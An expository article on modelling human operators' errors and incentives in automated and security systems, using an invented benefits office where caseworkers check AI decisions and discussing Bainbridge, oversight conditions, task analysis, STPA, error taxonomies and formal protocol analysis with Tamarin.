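# Modelling human operators' errors and incentives in automated and security systems

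## What a model of an operator is for

An operator model describes how a person behaves inside a technical system, in enough detail for a designer to predict where that person will fail and roughly how often. An operator is anyone whose actions a technical system depends on to work safely or securely. Examples are the guard watching the screens in an alarm station, the baggage screener at an airport, the control room crew at a power station, and the bank customer who has to confirm a payment before the money leaves the account. The customer is an untrained outsider, but still counts as an operator because the bank's defence against fraud depends on what the customer does at that moment.

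An overseer is an operator whose job is to check an automated system's decisions and correct the wrong ones. For example, a caseworker who reviews benefit decisions proposed by an AI system is an overseer. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses "oversight person" instead, because "overseer" has an ugly connotation in the United States.

### When the analysis assumes that people do as instructed

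Risk analyses tend to assume that operators will do what designers specify. Leveson (2012), in *Engineering a Safer World*, describes an Air Force system with a relief valve that the operator opened by command and a second valve in case the first failed. The risk assessment gave a low probability to both valves failing together, which was correct for the valves themselves. One day the operator commanded the first valve to open, and the "open" light came on but the valve stayed shut. The light showed only that power had reached the valve. The operator therefore had no reason to use the second valve, and an explosion followed. The backup worked only if the operator knew that the first valve had failed, and the assessment had missed the wiring fault that hid the failure.

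Formal models in computer security also depend on assumptions about people. Brostoff and Sasse, in *Safe and Sound*, give the example of Bell-LaPadula, a set of rules under which a program may not read data above its security level or write data below it. The rules work only if people log in correctly and as themselves. In practice, users shared passwords because the rules got in the way of their work, could not cope with the number of passwords they had, and chose weak ones because they did not know how attackers break in. Thron, Ki-Aries and colleagues (2026), in *A Human Factors-Cyber-Safety Framework for Risk and Requirements in Critical Infrastructure*, judge that cyber risk assessment still typically assumes stable human performance.

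In an invented example, an AI system at a benefits office proposes 1,000 decisions in a seven-hour day, and 20 of them are wrong. Four caseworkers split the checking and spend 90 seconds on each proposal. Checking takes 25 of their combined 28 hours, which leaves three hours among them for breaks and telephone calls. Each caseworker sees 250 proposals a day and on average five wrong ones, or one for every 75 minutes of checking.

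A manager who writes only "a human reviews every decision" in the risk assessment is in effect assuming that the review will catch all 20 of the day's wrong decisions. If it catches only 12, eight wrong decisions go out every day, each with a record that a person approved it.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) recounts the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. The Dutch data protection agency concluded that a risk classification system had played a part. Many families ran up steep debts, and some lost their homes.

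### Task, errors and incentives

To answer its question, the office needs a model with three parts. The first, a description of the task, records what the person must do, with what information and in how much time. A designer can use it to predict whether the job is possible. For example, if the proof of income is in a separate system that takes two minutes to open, a 90-second check cannot include it, and even a diligent operator will miss the mistakes that only the proof of income would reveal.

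The part of the model that covers errors predicts which wrong decisions a caseworker will miss while trying to catch them, and under what conditions the caseworker will miss more. Human error here means an unintended departure from what the task required, such as reading a monthly income as a weekly one.

The incentives part of the model covers cases where the person could do the check properly and chooses not to. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, with or without intent to harm. A caseworker who approves the last 30 files unopened to go home on time commits a violation, and so does one who takes a bribe. A designer who knows the caseworker's incentives can predict what happens to the checking when a proper check leaves the caseworker worse off.

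The same outcome can result from an operator's error or incentives, and the remedy depends on which. Brostoff and Sasse consider a company chairman whose laptop, containing unencrypted merger plans, disappears after a public talk. Company policy required encryption. He may have meant to encrypt the files but been distracted by the stress of the talk, or he may have found one more password too much trouble and never encrypted anything. Automatic encryption would deal with both problems. An on-screen reminder might help if he was distracted but would do very little if he was unwilling.

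### What automation leaves to people

Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why the people who remain in an automated system have a harder job than it seems. She wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

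Operators take over when something has already gone wrong, so a takeover demands more skill than an ordinary shift. But physical skills decay without use, and people recall knowledge well only if they use it often. The operator also lacks up-to-date knowledge of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act on an alarm at once has no time to do this.

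Bainbridge cites laboratory studies of vigilance for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. The operator is also asked to judge whether the machine is working well, even though the organisation installed it because it does the work better than the operator. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task" where human judgement was inadequate to begin with.

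Only some of this applies to the benefits office. A caseworker opens a new file every 90 seconds rather than watching a dial that never moves, so the half-hour limit applies loosely at best. The impossible task applies only in part, because a caseworker can telephone the claimant or read a letter that the AI system never received, and can check the system against what they learn. Loss of practice is the more serious worry. Caseworkers who used to decide claims themselves use that skill when they check the system, but their successors will have had no experience except checking. Bainbridge reported the same concern about the plants of her day, where former manual operators monitored the machines. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates her point that monitors without skill would not know what they were looking at or looking for. Bainbridge's final irony is therefore that the most successful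 automation may need the greatest investment in training.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own and occasionally ask the user's permission. The user has to pursue a goal and oversee the agent at the same time, and after enough requests stops paying close attention to them ("approval fatigue"). This is a position paper that relies partly on users' self-reports, so it supports the direction of Bainbridge's argument but gives little help in estimating the size of the effect.

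### Four conditions for effective oversight

Bainbridge shows how an overseer comes to fail, while Sterz and colleagues ask what has to hold for an overseer to succeed. They take reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and derive four conditions from it. An overseer needs all four, and each depends on a different mix of task, errors and incentives.

| Condition | What it requires | How the invented office could break it | Part of the model |
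|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can change the decision or its effects | An overnight update restores the AI system's original decision | Task |
| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the risk and about the action that would reduce it | The proof of income takes two minutes to open | Task and errors |
| Self-control | The person can decide on an action and carry it through, which includes holding attention | After 200 similar files the caseworker's mind wanders | Errors |
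| Fitting intentions | The person wants to reduce the risk | The caseworker mainly wants to finish 250 files | Incentives |

Because all four must hold, strength in one does not make up for a gap in another. Training caseworkers to spot bad decisions achieves nothing if the overnight update undoes their corrections. Some working conditions damage several at once. Sterz and colleagues list exhaustion as a threat to knowledge, self-control and intentions, and time pressure as a threat to knowledge and, in extreme cases, to the power to intervene. Accountability can make a person check a decision more carefully, but it can also lead them to leave a wrong decision alone because overriding it means filing a report.

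Laws on oversight cover overseers' intentions less than the other conditions for effective oversight. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. Sterz and colleagues compared the near-final 2024 text with their conditions and found provisions for overriding, stopping and understanding the system, but little that directly corresponds to fitting intentions. An office could follow the article's list and still pay its caseworkers per file, which gives them a reason to rush.

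Sterz and colleagues derived the four conditions from conceptual analysis, and they say that linking particular working conditions to them will in some cases take considerable empirical research. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough. People can debate that question using the number of wrong decisions caught.

### Chance and opponents

The failures considered in a safety analysis mostly happen by chance, so an analyst can learn a good deal from averages. In security, an opponent chooses when to attack and which weakness to exploit. Brostoff and Sasse think people make too much of this difference. They argue that a pedestrian should cross when no cars are coming, whether the danger is a careless driver or an assassin. That is good advice for the pedestrian, but it doesn't help an analyst estimate how often the pedestrian will be hit.

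Suppose the caseworkers in the invented office catch 80% of wrong decisions on most claims, but only 30% on one unusual kind that makes up a tenth of the work. If the 20 wrong decisions fall at random, they catch 15 on average. If all 20 come from a fraud ring that has noticed the weak spot and files only claims of the unusual kind, they catch six on average, even though the caseworkers themselves have not changed. For security, the model has to include the worst catch rate that an opponent could find and use, as well as the average.

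Security could borrow safety research's account of why people fail. Brostoff and Sasse wrote that calling users "the weakest link" repeated an old mistake in accident investigation, which blamed pilots and plant operators who were nearly always trying hard but had misleading displays, impossible tasks or too little training. They adapted a scheme by the psychologist James Reason that traces a failure from the person directly involved back through working conditions and line management to decisions at the top. Applied to the stolen laptop, the scheme points to a security department that never audited the machine and a board that probably saw security as a formality. They concede that the scheme depends on the expertise of whoever applies it, and that it identifies problems without showing how to fix them.

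### Leveson's objection

Leveson objects to the idea of operator error itself. Managers of American railways blamed careless workers for coupling accidents, which killed 16,000 workers between 1888 and 1894. Congress then required automatic couplers, and by 1896 the death rate had dropped by 35%. She distrusts the common claim that pilots cause 70% to 80% of aircraft accidents, because the less investigators know about an accident, the more likely they are to blame the operator. At Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979, one of the operators' major mistakes was following the utility's procedures.

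Breaking the rules is not a clear sign of fault either. Studies repeatedly find that operators, even in nuclear power plants, modify their written instructions, and the changes look quite rational given the workload and the time available. After an accident, an investigator can therefore easily find someone who broke a rule. Dobbe gives Leveson's lesson as "Operator error is a product of the environment in which it occurs" and applies it to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Most press coverage focused on the test driver, who had been looking at her phone. The federal investigators named her role as the probable cause, but they also faulted Uber for overseeing its drivers ineffectively and lacking adequate ways to deal with their complacency.

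This rules out any model that gives each caseworker a personal failure rate, as if the caseworker were a mechanical part. It is a much weaker objection to a model in which the rate depends on the 90 seconds, the screen and the daily target, because those are what Leveson wants designers to change. But she also holds that current methods of combining failure probabilities do not suit systems in which people make complex decisions, and that analysts who lack a number sometimes make one up.

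Thron and colleagues avoid the problem by not estimating probabilities. They compare operating conditions to see which makes a given error more likely, though so far only in an illustrative scenario. Such a ranking can help the office choose between two screen designs. But a manager deciding whether to use the AI system at all needs to know whether two or eight wrong decisions go out each day, which the ranking can't show. For that, the office needs an estimate with a range wide enough to reflect the uncertainty, and then a count of how many errors its caseworkers actually catch.

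## Describing the operator's task

Before the benefits office can estimate how many wrong decisions its caseworkers miss, it has to write down what they do with each file.

### Hierarchical task analysis

Hierarchical task analysis divides the goal of a job into smaller goals until the analyst can see where the work might go wrong. Researchers developed it in the 1960s to train process operators in the steel and petrochemical industries. *Hierarchical task analysis* (Stanton, 2006) includes error prediction and workload assessment among the method's later uses.

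Annett (2003), in *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, starts with the goal rather than a list of actions, because people doing complex work reach the same goal by different routes. Managers, designers and operators first have to agree on the goal and on what evidence would show that someone had reached it. Annett warns that they often describe behaviour when they need to describe an outcome. In the invented office, "the caseworker opens every file" describes behaviour, and a caseworker could do it 250 times a day without correcting anything. The office could instead define the goal as the outcome "every decision that goes out matches the evidence", which it can test on a sample of files.

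The analyst then divides the goal into operations. Each has an input that prompts the operator to start, an action, and feedback that shows whether the action worked. The whole task has the number 0, its parts are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the parts of operation 3 are 3.1, 3.2 and so on. For a single file in the invented office, the first level looks like this:

| Operation | Input | Action | Feedback |
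|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the file | The next case appears in the queue | Select the case | The name and case number match the queue |
| 2. Read the proposal | The AI system's proposed decision is on the screen | Note the amount, the start date and the reason | The caseworker can state what the AI system proposes and why |
| 3. Compare it with the evidence | The proposal gives figures for income, rent and household size | Check each figure against the claimant's documents | Every figure has a matching document or a mark against it |
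| 4. Decide | The comparison is complete | Approve, correct or telephone the claimant | None that day |
| 5. Record the decision | The caseworker has decided | Enter the decision and the reason | The screen confirms the entry |

Operation 4 has no feedback. A caseworker who approves a wrong decision finds out only if the claimant appeals, perhaps months later, and so has little chance to learn from the mistake. Annett thinks analysts commonly underestimate problems with feedback, partly because they write "do x" where they should write "achieve state x".

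The analyst also writes a plan, a rule for the order of the operations. Here the caseworker does operations 1 to 5 in sequence, but if a document is missing, she telephones the claimant and sets the file aside. Some plans, which Annett calls time-sharing plans, require the operator to pursue two goals at the same time.

An analyst could go on dividing operations forever, so the method needs a stopping rule. Annett's is to stop when the probability of failure multiplied by its cost is acceptably low. Suppose the caseworkers open the wrong file twice in 1,000 cases and lose a minute each time. That costs the whole office two minutes a day, and operation 1 needs no more detail. If operation 3 lets eight wrong decisions through each day, and some of them leave a family short of money for months, the analyst should continue:

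- 3.1 Find the proof of income.
- 3.2 Check what period it covers.
- 3.3 Convert the amount to a monthly figure.
- 3.4 Compare the result with the figure in the proposal.

A caseworker who mistakes a monthly income for a weekly one makes an error at step 3.2, and the office could prevent some of these errors by showing the period next to the amount.

Analysts seldom have measured probabilities at this point, and Annett lets them use estimates. A rough guess is enough to decide which operation to examine more closely, but not to predict how many errors get through. The method also doesn't supply a list of causes or remedies, so the analyst has to propose them and should then test them.

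### Stages and levels of automation

If the office has not yet bought its AI system, it has no settled task to divide up and must first decide how much of the work to automate. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offer a framework for this choice. They separate four stages of work, and a designer can set each one anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic. The stages, as PetroWiki, a petroleum engineering encyclopedia, summarises them, are acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. (IDHEAS-ECA, a method for estimating error rates in nuclear plants, uses a similar division into five functions.)

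In the invented office, the AI system collects the claimant's records, works out the entitlement and proposes one decision. A person is involved only at the decision stage, when a caseworker must approve the proposal before the payment software acts. The office could instead have the AI system mark figures that disagree with the documents and leave the decision to the caseworker. Caseworkers would then stay in practice at deciding claims but would probably need more than 90 seconds. The office could also let every decision go out unless a caseworker objects within a day. If a caseworker is off sick, the present design delays payments, while this one would send out 250 decisions that nobody has read.

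The framework makes such differences easy to see before a system is built, but it is less reliable as an account of what operators will do. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in real operating environments, agree with Kaber that models of this type may not describe behaviour in complex systems, and that their predictions can differ frustratingly from what people observe there.

### The operator as a controller

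Some accidents happen when the operator follows the right rule but has a false belief about what the machine is doing. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that grew out of Leveson's work, is the better choice for finding these. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) model the operator as a controller who sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The operator chooses commands using a set of rules and a mental model, which is the operator's beliefs about the process. In Leveson's relief valve accident, the operator's rule was sound, but the "open" light had given him a false belief about the valve.

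Leveson and Thomas derive the feedback an operator needs from the operator's responsibilities. An aircraft's crew has to disable the automatic brake controller if it malfunctions, so they need to know when it is malfunctioning, and the designer has to give them a fault signal. By the same reasoning, a caseworker who has to correct a wrong income figure needs to see the proof of income.

The invented office also needs someone to notice if the AI system starts getting one kind of claim wrong. That person would need the error rate for each kind of claim, but nobody knows it because each caseworker sees only a few wrong proposals of any one kind and no one combines the four caseworkers' corrections. The table of operations could not have shown this problem because it covers a single file, and the pattern appears only across many files.

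In an STPA diagram, people with more authority are higher up, commands go down and feedback goes up. The manager is above the caseworkers, who are above the AI system. A downward arrow means only that someone can give an order. Leveson and Thomas insist that it doesn't mean the order will be followed, since operators may ignore it, sometimes with good reason. The manager's instruction to check every proof of income therefore goes on the diagram, and the analyst has to consider what happens when caseworkers don't follow it.

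Analysts using STPA consider the worst case and do not estimate how often it will happen. According to France (2017), the method also gives them limited help in understanding why people behave as they do. She added guidance on why an unsafe action can seem appropriate to the operator at the time, and used the extended method to compare four versions of an automated parking system. In *Engineering for Humans*, France and Thomas (2017) applied it to the pilots' control of pitch in the 2009 Air France 447 accident.

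### The data-flow diagram of oversight

A caseworker deals with claimants and managers as well as with the AI system. An analyst can use a data-flow diagram, a standard tool in computer security, to map who can send information to whom and who can overrule whom. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) presents one for human oversight in general. Its external parties are the users of the AI system, the overseers' superiors and an external advisory board. Its internal parts are the AI system, the software that supports oversight, and the overseers, whom the paper draws as a process because they play an active part.

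Users send inputs to the AI system and receive its outputs, and they can report problems directly to the overseers. The AI system sends the overseers data about its operation, and they send back interventions, such as a correction or a command to shut down. The overseers pass the data to their software, which returns advice. They report to their superiors, who give them instructions, and they receive guidelines from the board.

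A privilege boundary is a place on the diagram where the parties' rights change. Ditz and colleagues include the right to intervene among these rights, and they draw five boundaries. Two separate the users from the AI system and from the overseers. The other three separate the overseers from the AI system, from their superiors and from the board. The overseers rank above the AI system and below their superiors. The board has no privileges inside the system, so it can advise the overseers but cannot change a decision.

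In the invented office, the users are the claimants, who make their reports to the caseworkers by telephone. Each caseworker has only 45 minutes a day for breaks and calls, so a claimant who knows that a decision is wrong may find it hard to get through. The boundary between the caseworkers and the AI system is also worth checking, because if an overnight update can restore the AI system's original decision, that decision overrides the caseworkers' in practice. The diagram does not show time or the order of steps, so it cannot replace the table of operations.

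### Work as prescribed and work as done

An analyst who describes the office manual accurately can still be wrong about how the work is done. Annett reproduces an analysis of a supermarket checkout in which the cashier refers difficult problems to a supervisor. Beside that step is a note that supervisors are not always at their desks. The procedure omits what cashiers do when no supervisor is there, but this is part of the real task.

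Annett suggests starting by interviewing experienced people, particularly about failures and shortcomings. Observation can confirm what they say but may reveal little about uncommon events. In the invented office, an observer who watches one caseworker for an hour sees 40 files checked, and on average fewer than one contains a wrong proposal. The observer will therefore learn almost nothing about how caseworkers handle errors. The caseworker may also follow the manual more closely than usual when watched, so the observer should compare the session with the software's record of how long caseworkers normally keep each document open.

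Interviews have a different weakness, since people do not always know how they do their work. Annett saw a case where even skilled operators were unclear about what guided an important decision. Investigators blocked some of the operators' sources of information and found that the operators were unconsciously relying on the sound of the machinery, not the sight of the product. The office could try something similar by hiding the AI system's stated reason on some files. If the caseworkers then approve far fewer proposals, they have probably been judging the reason more than the documents.

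The gap can also come from how operators understand their role. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on design workshops with 12 people who had grading experience. They worked in groups of three, two groups from computer science and two from psychology. Each participant had 20 minutes to check an AI model's grades for two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer.

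Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI model's. They soon found this inefficient, and many felt frustrated or unsupported. One knew the job was to oversee the AI model, but the layout looked like an exam, and they "reverted to old habits of grading exams". On reflection, participants preferred to check a subset of answers, such as those with zero or full marks, or those from students who would fail if graded harshly. Some also considered checking whatever was easiest or most fun.

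Faas and colleagues used the discussions to identify four requirements for an oversight screen. Overseers want to understand their role, understand how the AI system reaches its decisions, contribute something meaningful, and have contact with colleagues and the AI system. All four groups then designed paper screens that sorted or grouped the answers. Two groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual tests so that users would not feel obliged to grade each one. One group separated finding errors from fixing them. Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with a theory of what makes work satisfying, and produced twelve points for designers to consider.

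The workshops show that "check the AI system's decisions" is too vague an instruction. The invented office has to say whether a caseworker should decide the claim from scratch, verify certain figures or look for unusual cases, because these are different tasks and take different amounts of time. The workshops gathered experiences and designs, and did not test whether the new screens help people catch more errors. With 12 participants aged 20 to 32, they also cannot show how common the habit of redoing the work is.

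### Signs of a badly designed task

If something is missing from the finished description, only the operators can say whether the analyst overlooked it or the job itself lacks it.

An operator may lack the information needed for an action. If the AI system's proposal shows only a total income, a caseworker with three payslips cannot tell which of them the system counted. Information also sometimes reaches someone who cannot act on it, such as a receptionist who takes a claimant's complaint but cannot reopen the decision.

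An office may require a check but allot no time for it. Suppose the invented office times its written procedure and finds that opening the file takes 10 seconds, reading the proposal 20, comparing three figures with the documents 60, deciding 10 and recording 15. The total is 115 seconds, but the office allows only 90. At 115 seconds each, 250 files take almost eight hours, which is longer than the working day, so the caseworkers have to leave something out. They can't skip opening the file or recording the decision, because the software would show the omission, so they will probably cut the comparison.

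One person may also have two jobs that conflict. Ditz and colleagues give the example of a patient (the user) who talks to a chatbot for mental health support while someone else (the overseer) watches the conversation for signs of danger. Someone who asks an AI agent to reorganise their files usually has to fill both roles, which Mitchell and colleagues criticised. When the agent requests permission to delete a folder, that person wants the job finished as a user but ought to stop and look inside the folder as an overseer. In Annett's terms this is a time-sharing plan, and the data-flow diagram no longer has a boundary between user and overseer. If the designer cannot give the two roles to different people, the description should at least list them as separate operations, each with its own time and information.

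## Listing the errors and tracing what they lead to

Once the invented benefits office has a written description of the checking task, an analyst can go through it operation by operation and ask how a caseworker might depart from it. A list of error types makes the analyst less likely to overlook one. *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics* (Askarpour, 2020) reviewed ways to model people who work beside robots and found no widely used classification of human errors. Three of the best-known lists, by James Reason, Jens Rasmussen and Erik Hollnagel, sort errors in different ways.

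### Errors by cause

James Reason sorts errors by what the person intended. In a slip, the person has the right plan but does the wrong thing, as when a caseworker means to click "correct" but clicks "approve" beside it. In a lapse, the person forgets part of the plan, as when a caseworker is interrupted by a phone call halfway through a file and then records a decision without having checked the rent. In a mistake, the person does what she planned, but the plan is wrong. A caseworker who wrongly believes that income from a lodger doesn't count will approve every proposal that leaves it out. A violation is deliberate, as when a caseworker ticks "documents checked" without opening the documents.

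Moving the two buttons apart would prevent the slip, and a mark beside each unchecked figure would show the caseworker where to resume after the telephone call. Neither change would help with the mistake, because she thinks she is right. Until she is trained, she will repeat it on every claim with a lodger. The violation depends on her incentives, in this case what she gains by ticking the box.

Rasmussen sorts behaviour by how much conscious thought goes into it. Skill-based behaviour is routine and nearly automatic. After thousands of correct proposals, a caseworker may reach for "approve" before she has finished reading. In *What Are the Threats?*, Sempreboni, Bella and colleagues mention the same habit in computer security, where people repeat an earlier sequence of actions without considering whether it suits the present case.

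In rule-based behaviour, the person recognises a situation and applies a rule to it. "Monthly pay needs no conversion" is a good rule, but a caseworker who applies it to a claimant with a payslip every four weeks will understate the monthly income by nearly 8%. In knowledge-based behaviour, no rule fits, so the person has to reason the case out, as when a claimant has moved house mid-month while drawing wages in two currencies. A caseworker with 90 seconds will probably get some of these claims wrong however careful she is.

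Reason later combined the two schemes. Slips and lapses occur in skill-based behaviour, while mistakes come from using a bad rule, misapplying a good one, or reasoning badly about an unfamiliar case.

### Errors by visible form

Hollnagel's list leaves the person's mind out and describes only what an observer could see. Askarpour gives eight simple forms, which look like this in the invented office:

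| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Omission | The caseworker approves a proposal without opening the proof of income |
| Repetition | She enters the same deduction twice |
| Wrong order | She records the decision and then reads the documents |
| Too early | She decides before the claimant's latest payslip arrives |
| Too late | She corrects the amount after the payment has gone out |
| Replacement | She opens last year's proof of income in place of this year's |
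| Insertion of a step from elsewhere in the task | She selects the next case while still comparing figures for this one |
| Intrusion of an outside action | She types part of an email into the box for reasons |

More complex errors combine these. Askarpour lists stopping too early as undershooting, for example when a caseworker stops comparing after the first two figures match. In capturing, an unrelated sequence replaces the right one, as when a caseworker begins a change of address and drifts into the more familiar steps for a new claim.

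An analyst should use the visible forms of error to find out what could go wrong or to count errors in the software's records. To prevent an error, the analyst needs to know its cause, because the remedy depends on the cause, as with the stolen laptop. The records may show that a caseworker approved a file without opening the proof of income, but that omission could be a slip, a lapse, a mistake or a violation.

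Listing errors by their visible form also misses errors of perception. A caseworker who opens the right document at the right time but misreads a weekly income as monthly leaves the same record as one who reads it correctly.

Either kind of list can lead the analyst to look only at the overseer. A review by Barry Kirwan, which Askarpour summarises, also includes maintenance errors. In the invented office, a technician who loads last year's rent limits into the AI system could cause more wrong decisions in one evening than a caseworker could let through in months.

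### Generating errors by computer

An analyst can work through the single errors by hand when there are five operations and eight forms, but combinations soon become too numerous. Model checking automates the search. The analyst describes the machine, the person's task and a safety requirement in a formal language, and a program goes through every sequence of events that the description allows, looking for one that breaks the requirement. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) identifies Hollnagel's forms as one of the main ways to represent human error in this work. Several research groups added them to a task description and ran a model checker on the result.

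The invented office might require that no payment goes out until a caseworker has compared the income figure with the proof of income. If the caseworker can omit any of the five operations, the task has 32 versions. If she can also do the remaining operations in any order, it has 326. Many of these can't happen, since the software won't record a decision on a file that nobody has opened. But the program would find the version in which the caseworker reads the proposal and immediately approves it. The office could change the software so that the "approve" button works only after the caseworker opens the proof of income. A second run would find the version in which she opens the document and ignores it, if the analyst had described opening and reading as separate steps.

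A task description contains only correct behaviour, so the analyst has to add the errors. Cognitive models, which represent what a person knows and wants, can produce some errors on their own and also give a reason for them. However, Wang and Pinto point out that these models are more complex and so harder to verify.

Analysts also use formal models to look for mode confusion, in which the operator is wrong about what state the machine is in. One method describes both the machine and the operator's understanding of it, then searches for a point where the two descriptions differ. Leveson's operator, who took the "open" light to mean that the valve was open, made a similar mistake. Wang and Pinto note that the hard part is accurately describing what the operator believes.

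### Two ways to model a fallible person

Security researchers have a further difficulty, because an attacker may be trying to cause the error. They study protocols, which are fixed exchanges of messages. A bank's server, for example, might use one to confirm a customer's identity. A protocol gives each party a role, which is the steps it must carry out. Researchers usually assume that an attacker controls the network, but that customers follow their role perfectly.

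Basin, Radomirović and Schmid (2016), in *Modeling Human Errors in Security Protocols*, dropped the second assumption. They used Tamarin, a program for proving that a security property holds in every possible run of a protocol. If the property does not hold, Tamarin can produce a run that violates it, which shows the steps of an attack.

They define a human error as any departure from the role and deliberately ignore intentions and causes, so the definition includes violations. A customer who carelessly gives away a password and one who sells it look the same in the model.

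A fallible person can do everything an infallible person can, and other things too. Basin and colleagues use this to build two kinds of model. The "skilled human" model suits an expert who knows the procedure. It starts with an infallible person, and the analyst then allows certain mistakes, such as skipping one check through inattention. The "rule-based human" model starts with an untrained person who doesn't know the protocol and may do anything, including whatever the attacker suggests. The analyst then adds simple rules that this person always obeys. This suits a bank customer, who can't be expected to know every step of a login procedure but may remember not to tell anyone the password.

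Basin and colleagues took the idea for the two models from Reason's levels of behaviour, but their rule-based human is more reliable than Rasmussen's because it never misapplies a rule. A caseworker can misapply one by using a good rule on the wrong payslip.

The paper concentrates on this second model and gives it four possible rules:

- NoTell: never send a certain type of information to anyone. A private key is an example.
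- NoTellExcept: send it only to one named recipient, over a channel that nobody else can read.
- NoGet: never accept a certain type of information. A person with this rule ignores every link to a software update and relies on the updater inside the program.
- ICompare: whenever a message contains a certain type of information, compare it with what you already know, and do not accept it if the two differ.

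Each rule is a condition on the record of a run. In simplified notation, the formula for ICompare is:

For all m in Received(H) and all x in Items(m, t): x ∈ Known₀(H, t)

Here Received(H) is the set of messages that person H takes in during the run. Items(m, t) is the set of items in message m labelled t, such as "payment". Known₀(H, t) is the set of items labelled t that H knew from the start. In words, every item labelled t that H accepts must match what H already knew.

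Suppose a customer intends to pay £400 to her landlord. Under ICompare, Tamarin keeps runs in which she reads "£400 to landlord" on the display and discards runs in which she reads "£4,000 to J. Smith". It also keeps runs in which she never looks at the display, because she then has nothing to compare.

### The MP-Auth login

Basin and colleagues tried the method on MP-Auth, which Mannan and van Oorschot designed for people who log in from computers they cannot trust. The customer carries a personal device, such as a phone, that already holds the server's public encryption key. The login works as follows:

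1. The customer types the name of the bank into the computer, which contacts the bank's server.
2. The server sends its identity and a new random number through the computer to the phone.
3. The phone displays the server's identity. If it is the right bank, the customer types her user name and password into the phone.
4. The phone encrypts them so that only the server can read them, and sends them back through the computer.
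5. The server proves to the phone that it could read the message, and the phone displays "success".

The analysis assumes that the attacker controls the computer but not the phone, and that nobody else can use the phone. The protocol must guarantee to the server that the customer herself took part recently. Tamarin proved this guarantee for an infallible customer. For an untrained customer, it found an attack in which she types her password into the computer, which the protocol neither requires nor prevents. The attacker reads the password and can then produce every message the server expects, without the phone.

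The login becomes secure again if the customer follows one rule, NoTellExcept, which here means giving the password only to the phone. She does not need to understand the random numbers or the encryption. If a bank can teach its customers only one thing about MP-Auth, it should therefore teach them to type the password only on the phone.

### The unread OK button

MP-Auth also has a procedure for confirming a payment after login. The customer enters the payment on the computer, which passes it to the server. The server encrypts the details and sends them to the phone, which displays them. The customer presses OK, and the phone sends the server an encrypted confirmation. For this procedure, Basin and colleagues assume that the customer followed the password rule while logging in.

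The server should accept a payment only if the customer entered it. This requirement holds for an infallible customer but fails for an untrained one. The attacker uses the computer to submit his own payment, the phone displays that payment correctly, and the customer presses OK without reading it.

No useful combination of the four rules prevents this. ICompare and NoGet apply only to information that the customer takes in, and she has taken in none. A rule against ever sending "OK" would stop the attack, but it would stop every genuine payment too. A rule that allows "OK" only on the phone would not help, because she already presses it there.

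Basin and colleagues then redesigned the confirmation. The phone displays the payment together with a new, unpredictable code, which the customer has to type in instead of pressing OK. She can no longer confirm without looking at the display. Their Tamarin analysis showed that the protocol is still insecure for an untrained customer, because she can copy the code and ignore the payment beside it. But it is secure for a customer who obeys ICompare for payments. When she reads the display to get the code, she also takes in the payment details, and the rule requires her to compare them.

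That last step relies on the model's assumption that a customer who reads the code receives the whole message. A real customer may look straight at the code, and Basin and colleagues acknowledge that some people will enter it without making the comparison. The proof also assumes that the customer's own note of the payment is correct and that she doesn't misread it. The analysis therefore establishes that the redesign makes a simple rule sufficient, but only an experiment with real customers could show how many follow it.

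The "approve" button in the invented office has the same weakness as the OK button. The office could make caseworkers type in the income from each proof of income and have the software compare it with the proposal. This would be better than making them type in a code printed at the foot of the document, which they could copy without looking at the income. If typing in the income took ten seconds a file, it would use up almost 42 of the 45 minutes each caseworker has for breaks and calls.

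### Comparing protocols

Basin and colleagues also compared MP-Auth with five other login methods that use a phone. Most of these had no procedure for confirming a payment, so they added one where they could. The results for payments, again with a computer under the attacker's control, were:

| Method | Infallible customer | Untrained customer | Customer who compares payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP-Auth with an OK button | Secure | Insecure | Insecure |
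| MP-Auth with a verification code | Secure | Insecure | Secure |
| Cronto, which has the phone scan an encrypted image | Secure | Insecure | Secure |
| Google 2-Step, with a code sent to the phone | Secure | Insecure | Secure |
| One-time password by text message | Secure | Insecure | Secure |
| Phoolproof | Secure | Secure | Secure |
| Sound-Proof | Cannot confirm payments | Cannot confirm payments | Cannot confirm payments |

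Sound-Proof checks that the phone and computer are near each other by comparing the background noise each records. No addition to its messages could protect a payment from a corrupted computer.

Phoolproof succeeds because the customer enters the payment on the phone, which signs it before the computer sees it, so she has no comparison to skip. An earlier evaluation by Bonneau and others rated Phoolproof and Cronto equal in every security category, because the difference between them appears only when the analysis allows for human error.

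Even the result for Phoolproof is narrow, because the property requires only that the customer entered the payment, not that she wanted to make it. If a caller posing as the bank persuades her to enter a payment to a stranger on her phone, the property still holds even though she loses her money.

### Human mutations

In *X-Men*, Sempreboni and Viganò model human error by making small changes to the correct procedure. A model that lets an untrained customer do anything includes mostly behaviour unrelated to how real people go wrong. They study security ceremonies, which are protocols that include the people who take part and the objects they carry. In their view, users are neither attackers nor machines that follow the specification, and their errors can cause harm with no attacker present.

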